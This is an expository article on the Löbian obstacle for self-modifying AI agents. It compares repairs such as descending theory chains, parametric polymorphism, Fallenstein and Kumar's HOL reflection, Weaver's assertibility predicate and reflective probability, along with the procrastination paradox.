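Forbidding an agent to change its code would not remove the difficulty. One participant in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* suggested keeping an AI's reasoning and decision procedures fixed and letting only its beliefs change. Another argued that self-modification is not the key feature. A sophisticated agent should be able to see that new evidence will change its beliefs and judge whether it will make better decisions as a result. This requires it to reason about its own later reasoning, even if its code never changes. A system that does not reason about its future behaviour, such as a calculator, does not face the problem.

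### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is an earlier design for a program that rewrites itself based on proofs. It starts with some method of solving problems and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher can change any part of the program, including itself, once it proves that switching now has higher expected utility than keeping the present code and continuing to look for something better. Schmidhuber therefore describes the machine's rewrites as globally optimal, within the limits of what it can prove.

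Defenders of this design can reply that the machine only has to prove that a particular rewrite raises expected utility, not that its theory T is sound. This works for some rewrites. Suppose the machine finds a faster sorting routine that always gives the same output as the old one. It may be able to prove that the new version of itself will make the same choices sooner, and that acting sooner is better. Both versions rely on T to the same extent, so the comparison does not depend on whether T is sound.

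Rewriting the proof searcher is harder. A better searcher may find proofs that the old one would have missed, and so make different changes later. The machine must show that these later changes will be no worse than those it would otherwise have made. The new searcher will change the program only after proving that the change is worthwhile, but to rely on this, the machine must infer from the existence of a proof that the change really is worthwhile, which again requires reflection.

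Fallenstein and Soares derive the obstacle for an agent that compares expected utilities, so using expected utility does not by itself avoid it. Their agent has a fallback action for each observation, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component called a suggester. The suggester may propose another action, together with a proof in T that this action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, or the fallback if it is not. If T is sound, the action the agent takes always has at least as much expected utility as the fallback, whatever the suggester proposes.

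Now suppose the suggester proposes installing a successor that works in the same way. The parent can approve it by proving three claims:

1. The expected utility of installing the successor is the average utility of the successor's choices, weighted by the probability of each observation it might make.
2. If the successor always took its own fallback action, this average would be at least the expected utility of the parent's fallback.
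3. Whatever the successor observes, its actual choice is at least as good as its fallback.

For example, suppose the parent's fallback is worth 0.5 and the successor receives one of two signals with equal probability. The successor's fallback is worth 0.4 after the first signal and 0.6 after the second. The average is 0.5, so the second claim holds. If the third claim also holds, the successor will get at least 0.4 after the first signal and at least 0.6 after the second, so installing it is worth at least 0.5.

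The first two claims concern the environment and the fallback actions. The third requires the parent to show that the successor's proofs are reliable. If both agents use T, then by Löb's theorem T can prove reflection for these comparisons only if it proves that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. The fallback would then be the worst policy available, and the successor would not need a proof check.

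Fallenstein and Soares note that their design becomes essentially a Gödel machine if its fallback is to let the same machinery choose all future actions. The suggester must then prove that its proposal beats whatever that machinery would go on to do, which they expect to be very difficult. The Gödel machine can therefore still make rewrites that it can compare directly with its present code, but the obstacle blocks the general argument for trusting a new proof searcher. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities throughout and do not demand a proof of the final comparison, although he did not show that such agents tile.

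### Self-trust and the procrastination paradox

Designers might try to add the missing step as an axiom. The diagonal lemma lets them write a theory that extends ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and includes reflection for its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, this theory proves every statement, so an agent that used it could justify building any successor or taking any other action.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the harm with an example they call the procrastination paradox, which does not depend on the details of formal logic. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step, running the same code. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a sound argument that the button will be pressed later. Either way the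 button gets pressed, so waiting is acceptable. The agent therefore waits, repeats the argument at every later step, and never presses the button.

The example also fits their formal design, where pressing the button is the fallback action and has utility 1. Waiting has whatever utility the same agent obtains at the next step. If T could prove that the agent always does at least as well as its fallback, it would prove that waiting is also worth 1. The suggester could then offer this proof, and the agent would wait.

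If the agent uses ZFC instead of the self-trusting theory, this proof fails, so the agent defaults to pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as what prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC. They warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back, as two separate attempts had done.

### A weaker theory for each generation

The simplest repair uses a series of ever stronger theories like the one described earlier, but gives each successor a weaker theory than its parent's. T₀ is PA, and T₁ adds, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

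for every number n, if T₀ proves φ(n), then φ(n).

T₂ adds the same axioms about proofs in T₁, and so on up to T₅. If PA is sound, so are all these theories, because each step adds only true statements. Each axiom covers every number, so an agent that numbers its possible actions can use a single axiom to reason about all of them.

An agent that uses T₅ can now complete the argument for a successor that uses T₄, because step 2 follows from T₅'s axioms. It does not need a separate argument about later generations, because the T₄ agent will build a T₃ agent only if T₄ proves that this is good, and T₅ already proves that such proofs are reliable.

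| Generation | Theory | Strongest theory in the series it can approve | What its parent could prove and it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₅ | T₄ | |
| 2 | T₄ | T₃ | T₄ is consistent |
| 3 | T₃ | T₂ | T₃ is consistent |
| 4 | T₂ | T₁ | T₂ is consistent |
| 5 | T₁ | T₀ | T₁ is consistent |
| 6 | T₀ | None | T₀ is consistent |

The sixth agent can still act on its own proofs, but it cannot use this argument to approve another agent. Fallenstein and Soares describe the same construction starting from ZFC, where an agent that begins with T₇ can rewrite itself only seven times. They do not consider this a satisfactory solution.

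The agents also lose the ability to prove facts about ordinary programs. For any particular starting number, PA proves that the program which computes Goodstein sequences stops, and PA also proves that such a proof exists for every starting number. But PA cannot prove the general statement that the program always stops. T₁ can, because its extra axioms allow the step from "for every n, PA proves that the program stops on n" to "for every n, the program stops on n". If the goal requires the program to stop on every input, the fifth agent can therefore approve running it, but the sixth cannot.

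Starting with a stronger theory only postpones the end of the line of successors. Agents that start from T₁₀₀₀ can make a thousand approvals, one per generation. A theory that combines the whole series T₀, T₁, T₂, … can prove reflection for any one of them, so an agent that uses it can give its successor T₁₀₀₀ or T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. But it must choose one, and that choice fixes the number of further generations. Logicians can extend the series past this combined theory by numbering the later theories with infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so a line of agents that moves to a lower ordinal at each step must still end.

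## What ways round this obstacle have been found, and what does each cost?

The line of agents from T₅ down to T₀ ends because the series has a lowest theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft therefore tried a series with no lowest theory, in which each theory proves that the next one is sound. This removes the limit on the number of successors, but the theories prove false statements. Later repairs avoid this problem, mostly by restricting the goals that an agent can pass to its successors.

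### An endless chain of theories

Call the theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on. An agent that uses U₀ builds one that uses U₁, which builds one that uses U₂. The simplest definition takes Uₙ to be PA plus, for every sentence φ, the axiom

if Uₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ.

Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof, mainly by Will Sawin, that exactly one sequence of theories fits this kind of definition. It looks circular because each theory's definition mentions the next theory and no theory comes last.

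Unfortunately, the theories in that sequence are inconsistent. Each Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, and PA can verify this for all n at once because a single rule generates the whole sequence. PA can also prove that if one theory in the sequence is consistent, so is the next. If the next theory were inconsistent, the earlier one could prove this by checking the finite proof of a contradiction, which would contradict its own theorem that the next theory is consistent. So U₀ proves the statement C that, from some point on, every theory in the sequence is consistent.

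But PA with C as an extra axiom could prove its own consistency. If C holds, some theory in the chain is consistent and proves C, so adding C to PA cannot produce a contradiction. PA plus C is then inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. U₀ proves everything that PA plus C proves, so it is inconsistent too, and the same argument applies to every later theory. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* considers a similar reversal of Tarski's hierarchy, in which each truth predicate applies to sentences containing only higher-numbered ones, and notes that it would imply the simple chain of theories, so it fails for the same reason.

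The chain becomes consistent if each theory's axioms depend on a condition that the theory can check for its own number, but that PA cannot prove for all numbers. Let Z(n) be the statement that n is not the Gödel number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. The extra axioms of Uₙ become

if Z(n), then (if Uₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

Assume that ZFC is consistent. For any particular n, Uₙ can prove Z(n) by decoding n, so it still proves that Uₙ₊₁ is sound. But PA cannot prove that Z(n) holds for every n, since that would mean proving ZFC consistent. PA therefore cannot show that every theory in the chain proves the next one consistent, and the argument for a contradiction fails.

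No other contradiction appears either. ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, so there is a structure that satisfies ZFC's axioms and in which some "number" encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Any such number is nonstandard, meaning larger than every ordinary number. If N is the smallest one, Z(N) is false in this structure, so the extra axioms of theory number N have no effect. Theory number N − 1 asserts the reliability only of that harmless theory, and so on down to U₀. The axioms of U₀ are therefore all true in the structure, so they cannot contradict one another.

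However, not all of these theories are true of the ordinary numbers. U₀ proves that ZFC is inconsistent, although no ordinary number encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes the 2013 theories as consistent but unsound. Their advantage is that no generation is weaker than PA, however long the line of successors.

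### The procrastination paradox

An unsound theory can also lead an agent to neglect its goal, as the button-pressing agent did in the procrastination paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a version with one agent at each time step. An agent gets utility 1 if it or any later agent presses a button, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that agent n uses Uₙ and searches its proofs up to some generous length. If it finds a proof that a later agent will press the button, it waits. Otherwise, it presses. Let Later(n) be the statement that some agent after agent n presses the button. Uₙ can prove Later(n) as follows:

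1. Agent n+1 either presses the button or finds a proof of Later(n+1) in Uₙ₊₁, because that is how its program works.
2. If Uₙ₊₁ proves Later(n+1), then Later(n+1) is true, because Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is sound.
3. If agent n+1 presses the button, or if some agent after it does, then Later(n) is true.
4. So Later(n) is true.

Agent n finds this short proof and waits. Every other agent does the same, so nobody ever presses the button and Later(n) is false for every n.

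The argument uses only the fact that each theory proves the next one sound, so it doesn't depend on Z(n) or any other detail of the chain. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series of extensions of PA proves the next one sound, then each of them has only nonstandard models. Changing the axioms therefore cannot make such a chain sound.

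Each agent leaves the task to the next, but there is no last agent to do it. A known deadline removes the difficulty. The agent at the final step cannot prove that anyone will press the button later, so it presses it, and earlier agents that relied on it were right to wait. The finite series from T₅ to T₀ also avoids the difficulty. If PA is sound, an agent that uses T₀ cannot prove that an endless line of agents like itself will press the button, so it does so itself.

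A commenter on the same post found the paradox hard to take seriously, because infinite decision problems seem unlikely and many reasoning systems fail on them. That doubt is reasonable for tasks with deadlines, but an agent with an open-ended task may have no last step to reason from. An agent that wrongly assumed there would always be a next step would wait until time ran out.

### Proving the next theory consistent

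Fallenstein's note, based on work with Christiano, describes an endless chain of sound theories in which each proves only that the next one is consistent. We can build such a chain by changing the axioms of the previous one. Let Vₙ be PA plus the axiom

if Z(n), then Vₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If ZFC is consistent, the argument with the nonstandard number N shows that every Vₙ is consistent too. Nothing more is needed for the axioms to be true of the ordinary numbers, so the whole chain is sound.

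An agent that knows the next theory is consistent can trust its proofs of statements of the form "for every number m, ψ(m)", where a program can check ψ(m) for each m. If Vₙ₊₁ proved a false statement of this kind, there would be a counterexample m, and Vₙ₊₁ would also prove that ψ(m) is false, making it inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in Vₙ, so an agent using Vₙ can trust Vₙ₊₁'s proofs of such statements. Fallenstein and Soares give the example "up to time m, the AI does not destroy the world", for an AI in a computable environment. The warehouse robot's goal also fits, because a collapse would happen at a particular time and a program could detect it. An agent with such a goal can approve an unlimited line of successors.

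The statement that someone will eventually press the button does not have this form, because no single moment can refute it when someone might still press the button later. An agent that uses Vₙ therefore cannot take the second step of the procrastination argument, and because Vₙ is sound, it cannot reach the false conclusion any other way. The agent therefore presses the button itself. But it also cannot use this argument to leave the task to a successor that would press the button.

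Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that add up utility over time, provided that the weights on future steps have a finite total. Suppose that the utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. All the steps after the second can then add at most 1/4 in total. A fallback that earns 1 at the first step is worth at least 1/2. If a plan earns nothing in the first two steps, it is worth at most 1/4, so the claim that it is at least as good as the fallback is false.

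In general, a plan is at least as good as the fallback exactly when, for all numbers s and t, the plan's weighted utility through step s, plus all the weight remaining after s, is at least the fallback's weighted utility through step t. If the weights, their total and the utilities are computable fractions, a program can check each instance, so Vₙ can trust a proof in Vₙ₊₁ of this claim.

The drawback is that the distant future must count for very little. The agent would have to value a civilisation that flourished for long enough and then died out almost as much as one that flourished for ever. Some designers may accept this for a warehouse robot but not for an agent responsible for humanity's long-term future.

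Mathematical logicians have also studied such chains for properties stronger than consistency. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from a known limit on 2-consistency, which is stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness. No program can list a sequence of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. The paper examines when chains exist for other levels of consistency if the sequence need not be computable, and shows that the answer depends partly on how one presents the sequence. The limit on computable sequences is the one that matters for machines, because an agent must be able to write down its successor's theory.

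*An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) gives a stricter result for theories that also deal with sets of numbers. It shows that there is no endless sequence of suitable theories in which each proves the next sound in a stronger sense, one that covers statements about all such sets. This holds even for sequences that no machine could generate.

### Parametric polymorphism

Parametric polymorphism, an idea of Fallenstein's, lets every generation use the same theory. It adds to PA a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified number of remaining steps. One way to write the resulting theory, P, is to add for every formula φ the axiom

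for every number n, □φ(κ, n) → (κ > 0 → φ(κ − 1, n)),

where □ refers to proofs in P itself. In words, if P proves something about κ and κ is not zero, then the same thing is true of κ − 1. P can therefore trust its own proofs, but each use of this trust reduces κ by one.

The axioms are true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they hold trivially, because their condition κ > 0 is false. Suppose they are true when κ is 6. Then everything P proves is true when κ is 6, which means the axioms are also true when κ is 7. By induction, they are true for every value of κ. P is therefore consistent, and anything it proves about κ holds for every number. Löb's theorem does not lead to a contradiction here, because P never proves the unrestricted statement □φ → φ.

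To use P, the warehouse robot needs a goal that mentions κ. Let Good(a, t) be the statement that if the robot takes action a, no shelf collapses during the next t steps. The robot takes action a only if P ⊢ Good(a, κ). Suppose it wants to build a successor S that uses P and follows the same rule. It must prove Good(build S, κ), and it can do so as follows:

| Step | What P proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
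| 1 | If κ = 0, then Good(build S, κ) | There are no steps in which a shelf could collapse |
| 2 | Building S takes one step, during which no shelf collapses | The robot's description of the warehouse |
| 3 | If S then takes action b, □Good(b, κ) | S's code |
| 4 | If κ > 0, then Good(b, κ − 1) | The axiom for κ, from step 3 |
| 5 | If κ > 0, then Good(build S, κ) | One safe step followed by κ − 1 more |
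| 6 | Good(build S, κ) | Steps 1 and 5 |

We again assume that doing nothing is harmless. S can use the same proof to approve its own successor, so the design tiles. The designers, reasoning from outside, can conclude more than the robot can. Because P's theorems hold for every value of κ, the designers can conclude that the shelves will stay up for any number of steps they choose.

Later generations can also still reason about the Goodstein program, whereas an agent using T₀ had lost that ability. PA already proves that every case has a proof, so P can conclude from the axioms for κ that the program always stops if κ > 0. The robot can use this fact in any generation, because its goal is trivially met when κ = 0.

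Agents in the line of successors never discover anything about κ and can always tile, according to a participant in the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*. This follows from the argument above. P cannot prove that κ is less than a million, because that is false for some values of κ, and it cannot prove that κ is greater than zero either. The line therefore does not end with an agent discovering that κ has run out.

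Not knowing κ also prevents the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is for someone to press the button now or within the next κ steps. Pressing it now is certain to succeed. Waiting fails if κ is 0, which P cannot rule out, so the robot presses the button. As with the V chain, however, the robot cannot leave the task to a competent successor, even if it has good reason to. Parametric polymorphism works for goals such as avoiding a collapse, where running out of steps counts as success.

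### An implementation for programs that replace themselves

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) carried out a version of this idea in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. They formalised that logic inside itself and wrote software that proves instances of "if φ is provable, then φ". They distinguished the inner logic, which they reasoned about, from the outer logic, which they reasoned in.

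Fallenstein and Kumar use an earlier soundness theorem, which shows that anything the inner logic proves is true in every model of it, meaning every structure that satisfies its axioms. They build a particular model in which a given sentence of the inner logic means the same as the corresponding sentence outside. If the inner logic proves φ, then φ is true in that model and therefore outside. The automation takes about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proofs.

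The outer logic needs an assumption that the inner one lacks, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an uncountable size that cannot be reached from smaller sizes by forming power sets or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. Set theorists often study such cardinals, but if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, it cannot prove that any exist.

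One application is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. If every new version must keep the same installation mechanism, it is enough to verify the proof checker and the reflection principle once. The problem is harder if an update can also change the mechanism, because the system then needs a reflection principle that later versions can reuse, and a single inaccessible cardinal does not provide one.

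Their solution uses a statement LCA(t), which asserts in effect that there are t inaccessible cardinals of increasing size. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs version v only if it receives a proof that

for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v).

The reflection principle then gives LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v) for every t. This conclusion requires one more cardinal than the proof did, but installing v also uses up one update. So if the current version is safe apart from its updates, it is safe for t + 1 updates whenever LCA(t + 1) holds. It imposes the same condition on v, so v can keep the same rule or replace it with another that meets the condition.

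To trust the first version for any number of updates, the designers must assume LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger kind of inaccessible cardinal, would be enough. Their software proves the reflection principle, but they left building a self-modifying system to future work. They compare their method with Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker. Milawa requires a proof that the new checker accepts only sentences that the old one could prove. This avoids stronger assumptions, but it means no update can make new theorems provable.

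### Reasoning about what is assertible

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) changes what an agent must prove before it acts. Suppose an agent may act once it has proved a sentence A, and a trusted assistant reports finding a proof. The agent can conclude that A is provable (□A), but not A itself, so it has to check the assistant's proof line by line. Its designers could also let it act on □A, but that would not help an agent that has proved only "A or □A" without knowing which holds, or one that must prove "for every n, A(n)" and knows only that each instance is provable.

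Weaver introduces a predicate for sentences that are assertible, meaning that they have a perfect rational justification. We can write △A for "A is assertible". His axioms include the following:

- A → △A.
- If A → B and A are both assertible, so is B.
- "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is assertible or B is.
- "For every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when A(n) is assertible for every n.

Weaver's axioms include neither △A → A nor "△A or not △A" for every A, because adding either would cause problems with a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". One can prove from the axioms that L is false, but not that L is not assertible. One can prove only that if L is assertible, then so is a contradiction.

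Let S be a theory that extends PA, and let S△ be S with these axioms and a further one stating that all of its other axioms are assertible. Weaver shows that S△ proves □A → △A for all its own proofs at once. The axioms are assertible and each rule of inference preserves assertibility, so every line of a proof is assertible, including the last. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the conclusion is △A instead of A.

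Weaver adds the box rule, which lets the agent take any action on a proof of △A that it could take on a proof of A. A report that A is provable is then enough for the agent to act, and so is "A or □A", because A and □A each imply △A. If the agent knows that each A(n) is provable, it can infer that each A(n) is assertible, and therefore that "for every n, A(n)" is assertible. Weaver also proves that if S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, S△ never proves A with any finite number of △s in front.

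Weaver answers the objection that assertibility is too vague to reason about by giving exact axioms for it, but the axioms leave a great deal open. If S is consistent, they all hold in a structure where every sentence is assertible, including 0 = 1, so S△ can never prove that a sentence is not assertible. And if S is consistent but unsound, △A may be no evidence that A is true. For example, when S is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, S△ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The box rule is safe only if the designers are right that S is sound, and the agent still cannot make that judgement for itself.

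Approving a successor that will act on its own is harder, because the agent must approve all the successor's decisions in advance. Weaver suggests that the designers could avoid the problem by letting the successor prove theorems but not act. For successors that do act, he introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each equal to the next one plus 1. Agent i acts only if it can prove that its action makes the goal assertible to degree κᵢ, meaning that κᵢ copies of △ precede the statement that the goal is achieved.

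The first agent can then approve the second. It knows that the second will act, and only on a proof that its action makes the goal assertible to degree κ₂. Anything provable is assertible, which adds another △, so the goal is assertible to degree κ₂ + 1, which equals κ₁, as the first agent requires. The assumptions about the constants are consistent, because any finite number of them hold if κ₁ is large enough. But the constants descend endlessly, which is impossible starting from an ordinary number, so only nonstandard numbers satisfy all the assumptions. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that the problem of delegation, as currently posed, has a standard solution.

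This method of delegation permits procrastination. The first agent's proof requires the second agent to take some licensed action, and building a third agent is such an action. Each agent can therefore leave pressing the button to the next, with a valid proof every time, and the button may never be pressed. Weaver's theorem about false sentences does not rule this out, because it covers only a definite finite number of △s, and κ₁ is not a definite finite number. The box rule alone avoids this problem, as long as S is sound and the statement about the button is a statement of arithmetic.

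### Strength, goals and failures compared

Agents could also use a theory too weak for Gödel's second theorem to apply. Some theories of arithmetic can prove their own consistency but do not prove that every number has a successor. An agent using one of these could not prove that every time step has a next one.

| Repair | Strength kept | Goals covered | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weaker theory for each generation (T₅ to T₀) | Falls with each successor | Any | The line of successors ends |
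| Endless chain proving soundness (U₀, U₁, …) | At least PA | Any, but without reliable proofs | The theories prove falsehoods, and agents can put off the button for ever |
| Endless chain proving consistency (V₀, V₁, …) | At least PA | Goals whose failure a program could detect at some definite time, and suitable discounted sums | No general approval of successors for goals such as pressing the button eventually |
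| Parametric polymorphism | The same theory in every generation | Avoiding harm for the next κ steps | An agent cannot leave the button to a successor |
| Fallenstein and Kumar's implementation | Each version can keep the same update rule | Safety through any finite number of updates | Trust in the first version depends on large cardinals that ZFC cannot prove to exist |
| Weaver's delegation | The same theory in every generation | Any goal, but only as assertible to degree κᵢ | Agents can put off the button for ever |

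## Does it help to replace proof with probability?

Instead of requiring proof, an agent could give every sentence a probability, including sentences about its own probabilities, and act on what it considers likely. Christiano brought this idea to MIRI's November 2012 workshop, where the participants spent a week showing that one version after another failed. The version that survived appeared in a 2013 draft by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* quotes the 2013 draft's main claim that a language cannot contain its own truth predicate but can contain its own "subjective probability" function.

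### Probabilities for sentences about probabilities

We can add a symbol P to the language of a theory T, such as ZFC, so that P(φ) stands for the probability of the sentence φ. (Strictly, P applies to the Gödel number of φ.) The diagonal lemma then gives sentences equivalent to claims about their own probability. We want a function that assigns every sentence of this larger language a number from 0 to 1 and agrees with what the language expresses by P.

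The function should at least be coherent. That is, it gives probability 1 to every sentence T proves, and P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever T proves that φ and ψ are not both true. According to *Inductive Coherence* (2016), Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent function corresponds to a weighted mixture of complete consistent theories that extend T. A complete theory contains either φ or ¬φ for every sentence φ. If the theories that contain φ have 90 per cent of the weight, P(φ) = 0.9.

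Coherence alone does not connect the symbol P to the function. A coherent function could give φ probability 1 and also be certain of the sentence "P(φ) = 0". The 2013 draft excludes such cases with a reflection scheme. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The first inequality is a fact about the function P, stated from outside the language, and the second is a sentence in the language. For example, if P(φ) is 0.73, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies between 0.72 and 0.74". The same holds for any closer bounds on either side of 0.73, such as 0.7299 and 0.7301.

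The scheme also implies a converse. If P assigns positive probability to "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b", then that statement is true. Otherwise P(φ) would be below a or above b, and the scheme would require P to assign probability 1 to that, so "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b" would have probability 0.

### A liar sentence with probability one half

Let G be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2". The scheme fixes its probability:

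- Suppose P(G) is less than 1/2. Then P gives probability 1 to "P(G) < 1/2". This sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction.
- Suppose P(G) is greater than 1/2. Then P gives probability 1 to "P(G) > 1/2" and therefore 0 to "P(G) < 1/2". So P(G) = 0, which is again a contradiction.

The only remaining value is P(G) = 1/2. Since G is equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2", P also assigns probability 1/2 to that sentence and to its negation, "P(G) ≥ 1/2". Yet for any positive margin, P assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(G) lies within that margin of 1/2.

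This uncertainty is why the inequalities in the scheme must be strict. If the scheme used ≤ in place of <, we could take both a and b to be 1/2. P would then assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is exactly 1/2, and therefore probability 1 to G being false. That would make P(G) equal to 0 rather than 1/2, so no coherent function satisfies that version of the scheme.

The draft's introduction, as MIRI quotes it, presents the probabilistic scheme as an improvement on approaches such as Kripke's because it gives every sentence a probability. Those approaches don't limit how many sentences lack a truth value, and these sentences may include many useful statements about self-reference.

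The remaining error can still matter. Let G′ be equivalent to "P(G′) < 1". If P(G′) were less than 1, P would assign probability 1 to "P(G′) < 1" and therefore to G′, which is a contradiction. So P(G′) must be 1, and P also assigns probability 1 to the false sentence "P(G′) < 1", even though its error about the value of P(G′) is smaller than any positive number.

P also assigns probability 1, for each positive integer n, to the statement that P(G′) is greater than 1 − 1/n. T proves that any number below 1 is at most 1 − 1/n for some n. So P assigns probability 1 to the existence of an n for which P(G′) is at most 1 − 1/n, but probability 0 to each particular n having this property. An agent with beliefs of this kind could be certain that someone will press the button at some step while giving probability 0 to every particular step. The scheme therefore does not by itself rule out the procrastination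 paradox.

### The fixed-point argument

To prove that a suitable P exists, the draft considers the set of all coherent functions. For each coherent function Q, it takes every true inequality a < Q(φ) < b and writes it as a sentence about the symbol P. It then defines f(Q) as the set of coherent functions that give probability 1 to all of these sentences. A function satisfies the reflection scheme exactly when it belongs to its own set, so the proof must show that some Q belongs to f(Q).

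Every function in f(Q) gives the sentence G probability 1 if Q(G) is less than 1/2, and probability 0 if Q(G) is greater than 1/2. If Q(G) is exactly 1/2, the list contains only bounds on either side of 1/2, so different functions in f(Q) give G different probabilities, including 1/2.

A fixed-point theorem due to Shizuo Kakutani, in a version for spaces with infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that some Q belongs to f(Q) if certain conditions hold:

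- The set of coherent functions is non-empty, convex and compact. Convexity means that a mixture of two coherent functions is coherent. Compactness means that any infinite sequence of them has a subsequence that converges, sentence by sentence, to another coherent function.
- Each f(Q) is non-empty and convex. T has no axioms about P, so the inequalities on the list cannot contradict it, and some coherent function is certain of all of them. A mixture of two such functions is also certain of them.
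- Membership survives limits. If Q₁, Q₂, … converges to Q, and R₁, R₂, … converges to R, with each Rₙ in f(Qₙ), then R is in f(Q).

Strict inequalities are also necessary for the last condition. If a < Q(φ) < b, then a < Qₙ(φ) < b for all large enough n, so each of those Rₙ assigns probability 1 to the inequality, and R does too. With ≤, the argument could fail, because Qₙ(φ) might approach b from above and equal it only in the limit.

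The argument shows that a reflective P exists but gives no way to compute one. The draft also did not explain how an agent could use such a P to approve a successor.

### Coherence or self-knowledge

Philosophers were studying similar sentences at about the same time. Michael Caie's *Rational probabilistic incoherence* (2013) considers an agent with a sentence like G. If the agent knows its own degrees of belief exactly, it cannot be coherent, for the same reason that the non-strict scheme fails. Caie argued that rationality may therefore require incoherent beliefs, which Catrin Campbell-Moore disputed in a 2015 reply. The 2013 draft by Christiano and colleagues keeps coherence by giving up a little self-knowledge.

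*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that even a little exact self-knowledge is enough to cause trouble. "Typefree" means that probabilities apply to sentences that themselves mention probability. The paper starts from a minimal theory of such probabilities and adds a principle that many people would find natural: if φ has probability 1, then the sentence "φ has probability 1" also has probability 1.

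The resulting theory is inconsistent. Let L be equivalent to "L does not have probability 1", and suppose that L has probability 1. By the new principle, the statement "L has probability 1" also has probability 1. That statement implies ¬L, so ¬L has probability 1 as well, which is impossible. The theory has therefore proved that L does not have probability 1, which is equivalent to L, so it has proved L. But the theory gives probability 1 to whatever it proves, so L has probability 1, which is a contradiction.

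The contradiction arises because the theory applies this last rule to a consequence of the new principle. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* notes that a probability function might still satisfy the principle for every φ if the theory doesn't include it as an axiom. The paper also finds that a form of the opposite principle is inconsistent. Under that principle, an agent that isn't certain of φ is certain that it isn't certain of φ. The 2013 reflection scheme avoids the first contradiction because certainty of φ makes P certain only that P(φ) exceeds every number below 1.

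Campbell-Moore's *How to express selfreferential probability* adapts Kripke's construction and leaves some claims about probability undetermined, a drawback the 2013 draft was meant to avoid. For a liar-like sentence φ, the construction may settle only that the probability is at least 0 and at most 1, and not whether it is greater than 0 or less than 1. She also argues that principles about probability should use a truth predicate to move between a sentence and its name.

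### Can a machine compute coherent probabilities?

An agent that is a program also needs probabilities it can compute. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine how far this is possible for sentences of arithmetic. They show a conflict between two aims that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a logic of inductive reasoning: that it could express scientific hypotheses, and that a learning machine could use its probabilities.

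The conflict is sharpest under Gaifman's condition, which requires the probability of "there is an x such that ψ(x)" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers up to n satisfies ψ. This would prevent an agent from being certain that someone will press the button while giving probability 0 to its being pressed at any particular step.

However, a coherent function on arithmetic that satisfies Gaifman's condition must assign 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one. PA proves or refutes every statement that can be checked mechanically on particular numbers, so each of these gets probability 1 if true and 0 if false. Gaifman's condition then gives a "there is" statement about such checks probability 1 if it has an example and 0 if it does not. A "for every" statement is the negation of a "there is" statement, so it also gets the correct value.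 Repeating this argument for longer strings of quantifiers covers every sentence of arithmetic. Tarski's theorem implies that no formula of arithmetic can define such a function, so no program can compute it.

Without Gaifman's condition, a program can compute coherent probabilities in the limit. One construction goes through all the sentences of arithmetic in order and adds each one to PA, unless PA and the sentences already added refute it, in which case it adds the negation. The result is a complete consistent theory. A function that gives 1 to the sentences in the theory and 0 to all others is coherent, and a mixture of several such functions gives some sentences intermediate probabilities and can respond to evidence. To compute these probabilities, the program starts by assuming that no refutation exists, revises that assumption if it finds one, and eventually settles on the right answer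 for each sentence.

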